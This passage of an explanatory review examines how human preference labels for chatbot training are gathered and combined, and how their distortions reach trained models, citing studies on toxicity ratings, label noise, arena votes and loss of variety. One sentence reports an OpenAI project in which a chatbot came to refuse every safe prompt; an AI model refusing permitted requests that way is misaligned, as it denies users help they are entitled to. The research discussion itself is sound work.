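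The graded scales that many annotators use already give developers a cruder measure of how strong a preference is. People may disagree about what "much better" means, but keeping the grade takes no extra work, and an interruption during labeling doesn't change it.

### Spreading a labeling budget

Suppose a developer can afford 10,000 labels. The developer can ask more people to get a better picture of the population, collect more labels per person to learn how firmly individuals hold their views, or collect more labels per prompt to see which prompts divide people.

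We learn less about the population from several labels by one person than from the same number by different people, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between two answers by the same person is 0.1, the budget yields the following.

| Labels per person | People | Equivalent number of independent labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 9,091 |
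| 10 | 1,000 | 5,263 |
| 100 | 100 | 917 |

For the same total number of labels, collecting two per person instead of one reduces precision by about 9%, a loss worth accepting because it makes it possible to detect lasting differences between people. The loss is larger if the second question repeats the first, since answers about the same pair are more closely related. In the divided population their correlation is 0.69, so 10,000 labels collected this way would be only about as informative as 5,900 independent ones.

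The error bounds of Gölz and colleagues support the same conclusion. The main term at first depends only on the total number of labels, so it is the same for ten labels from each of 1,000 people as for one from each of 10,000. Beyond a certain number of labels per person, which depends on how rarely the least common response appears in the comparisons, only adding people reduces this term. A second, smaller term shrinks only as the number of people grows, however many labels each person gives. The bounds are upper limits with unspecified constants, so they can guide a labeling budget but can't give exact numbers for it.

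A developer with 10,000 labels can find out which prompts are contested by collecting five labels on each of 2,000 prompts instead of one on each of 10,000. But if those five labels come from people who each label only a few prompts, the developer still doesn't know how strongly each side feels. Labeling all 10,000 prompts would also teach the reward model about a wider range of requests. For factual questions, where disagreement is mostly error, that wider range or a few extra labels per prompt is probably worth more than knowing who gave each label.

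For questions of value, a developer can get some of the benefits of both many labels per prompt and many labels per person by giving annotators overlapping sets of prompts. If 500 people each judge 20 prompts from a set of 1,000, each prompt gets an average of ten labels, and each person leaves a short record of their tastes. Meta's Community Alignment dataset comes close to this, with about 65 comparisons per annotator and at least ten annotators on some prompts.

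An annotator who ranks several responses supplies linked comparisons, but developers often split such rankings into separate pairs, which discards the link. Keeping the ranking intact requires no extra annotation. Halpern and colleagues also describe a proof that asking people for the best of three responses, instead of the better of two, recovers nearly everything about how their preferences are distributed, again under assumptions about the form of those preferences.

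Linking each annotator's answers can also reduce their privacy. Vendors have to know who did which task in order to pay for it, so the main decisions are what they pass on and how long anyone keeps it. Two linked answers to yes-or-no questions reveal little about a person, since there are only four possible combinations. Twenty answers allow about a million combinations, enough in principle to single out one annotator in a large workforce, and answers about religion or politics are sensitive even without a name attached. Recording response times instead avoids the need for identifiers, but it gives employers another way to monitor workers.

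Shirali and colleagues' correction requires only a record that two labels came from the same person. A random code that expires after two tasks would be enough, without a name or demographic profile. Modeling individual annotators or checking whether someone's views are stable requires longer records. A developer could collect those from a smaller group of volunteers, pay them for the extra disclosure, and leave everyone else's labels in anonymous pairs.

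## How much of the distortion reaches the trained model

A flaw in the labels affects users only if it changes what the trained model writes. Much of the evidence so far doesn't show whether this happens. Muhumuza and colleagues, for example, found that majority voting makes hate speech classifiers overconfident, but they only hypothesize that the reward models behind chatbots have the same problem. To find out, researchers have to train the same model on different versions of the labels and compare the results.

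### Seven chatbots trained on different groups' ratings

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports several such comparisons, based on ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. The prompts all concerned gender, and many were hostile. A chatbot without safety training wrote the responses, and it was sometimes told to answer with empathy or as someone who believes in patriarchy. Each participant rated five responses on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. About three people rated each of the 1,761 responses, and their ratings differed 85% of the time.

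The researchers report that men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. That figure is a difference in odds (an odds ratio of 0.82), so the difference in the share of people who agreed is smaller. If 50% of women agreed that a response was toxic, about 45% of comparable men would. By the same conversion, if 50% of White participants found a response emotionally aware, about 59% of Black participants would.

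The researchers then fine-tuned seven chatbots, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group's ratings at a time. They used equal numbers of ratings from the groups they compared, and GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' responses. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower than models trained on men's. The share of responses showing emotional awareness was 4.9 percentage points higher for models trained on liberals' ratings than for those trained on conservatives', and 4.6 points higher for models trained on White participants' ratings than for those trained on Black participants'.

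Annotators' backgrounds therefore affect the model, though the effects are small and people within each group also disagreed a lot. Which models are better is less clear. Black participants found the original responses more emotionally aware than White participants did, so the two groups seem to apply different standards, and GPT-4o-mini's scores may be closer to one group's standard. Its scores agreed with two human experts' scores 85% of the time on 50 responses. But the researchers didn't ask members of each group to judge the model trained on their own group's ratings, which would be the natural test of whether it serves them.

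### What happens when ratings conflict

Ali and colleagues also trained the chatbots on everyone's toxicity ratings, combined in five ways.

| Treatment of conflicting ratings | Change in toxicity after training |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | −0.229 |
| Take the majority rating, with ties broken at random | −0.158 |
| Use one person's rating | −0.146 |
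| Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

They conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that inclusive methods make models safer. The averaging result supports the first conclusion, because averaging reduced toxicity far more than majority voting did, even though both methods use the same raters and leave one label per response.

However, the explanation may have little to do with minority views. Three people using a five-point scale will often give three different ratings, and the majority rule then picks one of them at random. If the ratings are 1, 2 and 5, the average rounds to 3, but the majority rule could pick 1, 2 or 5. This would explain why majority voting hardly did better than using one person's rating. The unanimous version also had only about 260 responses to learn from, so its poor result is partly due to a shortage of data. Toxicity scores also don't measure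 whether a model represents minority views, since a chatbot could become much less toxic and still ignore what a minority wants from it.

Reducing the detail of the ratings had a smaller effect. Training on five-point ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for three points and 0.198 for two. The researchers made the shorter scales by merging points after the ratings were collected, and they dropped neutral ratings from the two-point version. The experiment therefore shows that training lowered toxicity less when detail that annotators had already supplied was discarded, as happens when developers reduce "much better" to chosen and rejected. It didn't test how people would answer on a shorter scale.

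In this study, decisions made after the ratings were collected mattered at least as much as who gave them. Switching from majority voting to keeping every rating changed toxicity by 0.084, more than twice the difference between women's and men's ratings.

Training on pooled comparisons for toxicity and emotional awareness involved a trade-off. The reduction in toxicity shrank from 0.243 to 0.159, and emotional awareness was no better than after training for either quality alone. The two goals can conflict within a single response, since 21% of the responses that participants rated as emotionally aware also received a toxic rating. The pooled data didn't record which quality each comparison was about, so this is another case of hidden context.

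The training method made an even larger difference. The results above come from Direct Preference Optimization, which skips the reward model. The researchers also tried GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores several new responses to a prompt against one another. With the pooled ratings, GRPO reduced toxicity by only 0.020. Participants had rated existing responses, not the new ones GRPO generates, so the gap may be due more to this setup than to a general difference between the methods. But it shows that how strongly the same ratings affect a model depends on how a developer uses them.

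### Random errors and errors in one direction

Random annotation errors largely average out. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) added known amounts of three kinds of random error to the labels for two tasks. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, each additional 10 percentage points of error lowered the trained model's win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model when 45% of the labels were wrong, and became harmful only at 50%, where the labels are random.

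The damage accelerates as more labels are reversed. Suppose everyone prefers response A to response B, but a fraction ε of the labels are reversed. A's lead over B, as a share of the votes, is then 1 − 2ε, and a developer needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels to detect it as reliably as with no reversed labels.

| Labels reversed | Lead of A over B | Labels needed, compared with no errors |
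|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60 points | about 3 times |
| 30% | 40 points | about 6 times |
| 40% | 20 points | 25 times |
| 45% | 10 points | 100 times |

A large project can tolerate about one label in five contradicting the annotator's usual choice, the rate suggested by the small retest of ChatGPT users. Ghafouri and colleagues, who doubt that many labels reflect real preferences, accept that the usual assumptions plausibly hold when one response is clearly better than the other. In those cases, disagreement is mostly random error, and combining labels removes it.

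Errors that all point the same way are much more damaging. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, found that visitors to LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) tend to vote against refusals even when the other response is unsafe. The researchers trained a reward model on these votes, and it was right on 8.9% of safety test questions, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Random error tends to pull a model towards guessing, so a score this far below chance means the model had learned to prefer the wrong answers.

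They then reversed the 1,000 votes that showed the pattern most strongly and retrained the reward model. Its safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss on other subjects. In the OpenAI project where a chatbot ended up refusing every safe prompt, the lopsided safety ratings made up only 1% of the training data. A developer who knows that 5% of labels are wrong therefore knows little about the likely damage without also knowing whether the errors push the model in the same direction.

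The LMArena test covers only the reward model, so it doesn't show how a chatbot trained on the corrected votes would behave. Whether the correction removed a distortion also depends on the standard used. Reversing the votes added 1,000 errors if the standard is what LMArena visitors wanted at that moment, but removed 1,000 if it is the safety policy of most developers.

### What audits of preference data can show

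Training a model on each version of a dataset is expensive, so some researchers look for patterns in the labels instead.

*Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) classified texts by the human value they mainly expressed. A team of five coded 6,501 texts from Anthropic's early dataset by hand, then trained a small language model to classify the rest of that dataset and two others. Of the hand-coded texts, 37% mainly expressed information seeking, 31% wisdom or knowledge, 6% well-being and peace, and 3% justice and human or animal rights.

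These shares describe what people and chatbots talked about, not what annotators preferred. The researchers classified both chosen and rejected responses. For one of the other datasets, OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, they used the first answer to each question whether or not annotators had preferred it. If someone asks for a bread recipe, both responses may well count as information seeking, so the annotator's choice doesn't change the total. To find out what a model would learn from the labels, an auditor has to compare the chosen responses with the rejected ones.

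*Feedback Forensics* (2025) makes that comparison for a list of traits chosen in advance. Annotators favoured longer responses in MultiPref, PRISM and votes from a chatbot arena. They also favoured politeness in MultiPref and PRISM, but politeness made almost no difference in the arena.

Movva and colleagues' method doesn't need such a list. Software breaks down the differences between paired responses into 32 features, about four of which apply to a typical pair. A language model describes each feature in words, and a regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of being chosen over another of the same length. Across seven datasets, these features recovered about two thirds of a full reward model's ability to predict people's choices.

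The results show that a lot depends on the responses annotators see, because annotators can't express a preference about something that doesn't vary between those responses. Participants in PRISM and in Meta's Community Alignment project received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses differed mostly in style and in whether the chatbot engaged with the topic at all, whereas Community Alignment's differed in content.

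Labels from different crowds can also contradict one another. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena, but less likely in Anthropic's early dataset. LMArena's voters also favoured an informal tone, which PRISM's participants disliked. Developers often train on mixtures of such datasets, so one reward model can be trained on opposite preferences without any record of which crowd each came from.

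An audit finds correlations, which can mislead. In the Community Alignment data, responses that emphasised sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win. This may not reflect hostility to environmentalism, since 75% of the annotators placed themselves at the political centre or on the left. After reading examples, the researchers concluded that annotators disliked sustainability advice where it was irrelevant to the prompt. A reward model might still learn to penalise the subject everywhere because, as the researchers point out, a model can learn a feature that didn't cause people's choices. Developers can use an audit like this to decide what to look for in the trained model, but only a training experiment can show whether it appears.

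### A taste for familiar text

A chatbot asked five times for a joke about coffee may tell the same one each time. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trace part of this repetition to annotators' preference for familiar text. They took 6,874 pairs of responses that NVIDIA's annotators had rated equally correct. They measured how typical each response was by its probability under a base model, which has only learned to continue text. On average, the annotators rated the more typical response in a pair as more helpful.

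The researchers describe the learned reward for a response y as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

where r_true is its real usefulness, π_ref(y) is the base model's probability of writing it, and α is the strength of the taste for typical text. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65 with two different base models, both clearly above zero. If λ is again the penalty for moving away from the starting model, idealised training produces a policy

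π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/λ), with γ = 1 + α/λ

When several responses are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the power γ changes their shares. Suppose the base model tells its favourite coffee joke 40% of the time and six equally funny ones 10% of the time each. If α equals λ, γ is 2 and the trained model tells the favourite 73% of the time. If α is three times λ, γ is 4 and it tells the favourite 98% of the time. A slight preference for the familiar can therefore remove most of the variety, even though no annotator objected to variety.

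The derivation shows what would happen if annotators preferred typical text, but the evidence that they do is correlational. Two equally correct responses may differ in clarity, and clearer writing could be both more probable and more helpful, in which case α would partly reflect quality. The estimates also don't measure how much of the repetition in real chatbots comes from the labels.

Other research attributes some of the loss of variety to preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, preserved variety and preference training reduced it. After preference training, the model gave answers with the same meaning every time it was asked between 40% and 79% of the questions in a truthfulness test. Many such questions have one correct answer, so this isn't always a fault.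 The review also cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a recurring story about a lighthouse and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in one model's later training data. Example texts can evidently reduce variety too. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) shows that supervised fine-tuning can also leave a model too varied, depending on the model and the data.

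If annotators share the preference for typical text, hiring more of them won't remove it. Splitting the work may also hide the resulting loss of variety, which is visible only across many answers. An annotator who sees one coffee joke can't tell that 300 colleagues approved the same one.

Much of the variety survives in the trained model, however. In the experiments, asking for five responses with their probabilities instead of a single response increased variety in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. Users who prompt this way can undo part of the effect, but those who ask for a single response will still get the usual one.

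### The experiment that would isolate splitting

None of these experiments varies how the work is split while keeping the people, prompts and pay the same. Ali and colleagues changed whose ratings they used and how they combined the ratings, but every participant rated five separate responses. The noise experiments added errors without changing how anyone worked.

Two projects described earlier come closer to measuring this, but neither compared one person doing a whole job with several people each doing part of it. DeepMind's Sparrow team changed the question that annotators answered. It trained better classifiers from judgements about specific rules than from general judgements of the same conversations, so splitting a question into criteria helped in that case. The simulated shopping experiment changed what the judge knew, and a chatbot trained on verdicts given after the outcome served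 people much better than one trained on immediate verdicts.

A direct test would be affordable. A developer could recruit one pool of annotators at one hourly rate and randomly assign them to three groups. The first would follow entire conversations and judge related prompts together. The second would judge the same comparisons one at a time, in random order and without the surrounding conversation. The third would work like the second but with the full conversation visible. The developer would train the same model on each group's labels and ask the people who wrote the prompts to compare the results. Comparing the second and third groups' models would show how much of any difference comes from missing context.

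Without such a test, the existing studies can show that particular faults in labels reach the model, but not what share of those faults comes from splitting the work. Haste and vague guidelines would cause faults even if one person judged everything.

### Whether pretraining outweighs the labels

A sceptic might argue that labels matter little because a language model acquires most of its knowledge and habits from pretraining, when it learns to continue huge amounts of text. In idealised preference training, the two influences combine in a simple way:

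odds after training = odds before training × exp(score gap/λ)

Suppose the starting model writes the longer lunch-break reply nine times for every short one, while 70% of annotators prefer the short one, giving a score gap of 0.85. If λ is 1, training shifts the odds toward the short reply by a factor of 2.3. This isn't enough to outweigh pretraining, so the model still writes the longer reply about 79% of the time. If λ is 0.1, the factor is about 4,800. The labels then far outweigh pretraining, and the trained model writes over 500 short replies for every longer one.

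Real training usually stops before reaching this ideal result, and it can only reinforce responses that the model sometimes writes. A model that never mentions a legal right won't learn to do so from comparisons between its own answers. Pretraining therefore limits how much the labels can change the model, but within those limits a modest majority can have a large effect.

Ali and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Training on about 5,500 ratings lowered their chatbots' toxicity by 0.242 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a small amount of feedback changed behavior learned in earlier training. The difference between models trained on women's and men's ratings was about a seventh as large. Most of what the chatbots learned about toxicity therefore seems to have been common to both groups' ratings. These were small models without safety training, though, and a leading company's model may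 have less left to learn from a few thousand ratings.

### The people behind automatic feedback

Developers can also replace many human labels with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether code passes its tests or a mathematical answer is correct, and the model learns from the result. This avoids the distortions caused by annotator fatigue, majority votes and a preference for familiar text. People still choose the problems and write the tests, though, and a test that checks only whether code runs doesn't measure whether anyone else can read it. Programs also can't verify questions of judgment, such as how bluntly to write to a manager about missed lunch breaks.

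AI feedback covers more of these cases. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares responses according to written principles, and the reward model is trained on those comparisons. An AI judge can read an entire conversation at little extra cost and apply the same instructions to every item, which removes some of the practical reasons for splitting the work.

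When an AI judge applies written principles in place of annotators, people still write the principles, decide how to handle conflicts between them, and choose the prompts. Ali and colleagues object that fixing the principles in advance bypasses disagreement among people. The judge has usually learned from earlier human feedback, so it may pass the preferences in that feedback on to the new model. People also have to check the judge. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that their doubts about unstable answers apply to Constitutional AI and to model evaluations wherever human judgements serve as the standard.

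An AI judge also changes how errors combine. Annotators' independent errors mostly cancel out in a majority vote, but if one AI judge with a 20% error rate judges each item 100 times and gives nearly identical verdicts, the majority is still wrong about 20% of the time. Using several judge models would help only if their errors differed.

Project Lily suggests that OpenAI still found human ratings useful in 2026, though outsiders can't tell how much weight the company gives them relative to automatic feedback. Human preferences probably do matter less for code and mathematics. But for tone, controversial subjects and personal advice, automatic feedback mostly moves human judgement to an earlier stage, where fewer people are involved.

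### Comparing the remedies

One response to conflicting preferences is to stop combining them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that training on pooled labels serves an average user who may not exist. It cites gains of 15% to 30% from personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark with tasks such as predicting a person's product ratings and writing headlines in their style. Knowing a person's past behaviour helps with these tasks, so the gains don't show how much personalisation would improve a chatbot's advice.

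The improvement is smaller when the task is to predict which response someone prefers. Movva and colleagues found that Community Alignment annotators disagreed far more about paragraphs versus bulleted lists than about any other feature. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Learning each person's taste on this one feature from 16 conversations improved a standard measure of prediction by up to 1.1%. The researchers deliberately personalised only formatting, which carries little risk of feeding people's political views back to them. Methods that personalise everything might predict preferences better, but they would be harder to inspect.

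Knowing a person's background may not improve prediction at all. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a model that used features of the responses but nothing about the annotator had a prediction score of 65.6. Adding demographics lowered the score by 0.3 and adding people's stated priorities lowered it by 0.1, but neither change was distinguishable from zero. In a related test, people's concrete feedback in other conversations improved prediction by only 0.13. In jury learning, too, individuals' own labels helped more than their demographics.

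Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, offers a cheap way to learn from individuals' labels. The method learns a small set of shared reward functions and gives each person a set of weights on them. A person's reward for a response is the weighted sum

R_person = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + w_K V_K

where the V's are the shared functions and the w's belong to the person. Fitting a new person requires only the weights, and Freedman cites research in which ten comparisons were enough. When the chatbot has to give everyone the same answer, a jury of these personal models ranks several candidate responses and a voting rule picks one. Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, whose winner doesn't change when someone adds a near-copy of an existing response.

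The voting stage makes the choice of voting rule visible, and Freedman shows that both the rule and the composition of the jury can substantially change the result. But the jurors were simulated people with values attributed to the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. The experiment shows that the method can be built, but provides little evidence about whether real users would be happier with it.

Group-aware methods are a compromise between one model for everyone and one for each person. MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty et al., 2024) trains the policy to do as well as possible for the worst-off group. In the divided population described earlier, 70% of people value the short message at 2 and the longer reply at 0, while 30% value the longer reply at 6 and the short message at 0. If the policy writes the short message with probability q, the majority averages 2q and the minority averages 6(1 − q). The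 smaller of these is largest when they are equal, at q = 0.75, where both groups average 1.5. Always writing the longer reply would raise the overall average from 1.5 to 1.8 but give the majority nothing, and always writing the short message would give the minority nothing.

Answering this requires comparing the two groups' utilities, which anonymous labels don't allow, and finding the right groups. Ali and colleagues' figures suggest that demographic groups are a crude choice, since people within each group disagreed about as much as people in general. NUTMEG's separate labels for each group had mixed results, perhaps for the same reason. Distributional reward models, context-aware reward models and paired labels can supply some of the missing information, but developers who use them must still choose whose preferences to follow when people disagree.

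Another approach is to use public input to revise the written rules that guide annotators and AI judges, as OpenAI did in its 2025 collective alignment work. This suits questions on which people should have authority, such as how a chatbot handles political controversy, and everyone can read the resulting rules. Condensing the input can still remove disagreement, as happened in the compact version of CoVal, OpenAI's collection of crowd-written criteria. Changing the rules also does not show how much a model's behaviour has changed. To measure that, a developer would have to train one model under the old rules and another under the new ones, then ask the people it had consulted to compare the two models' answers.
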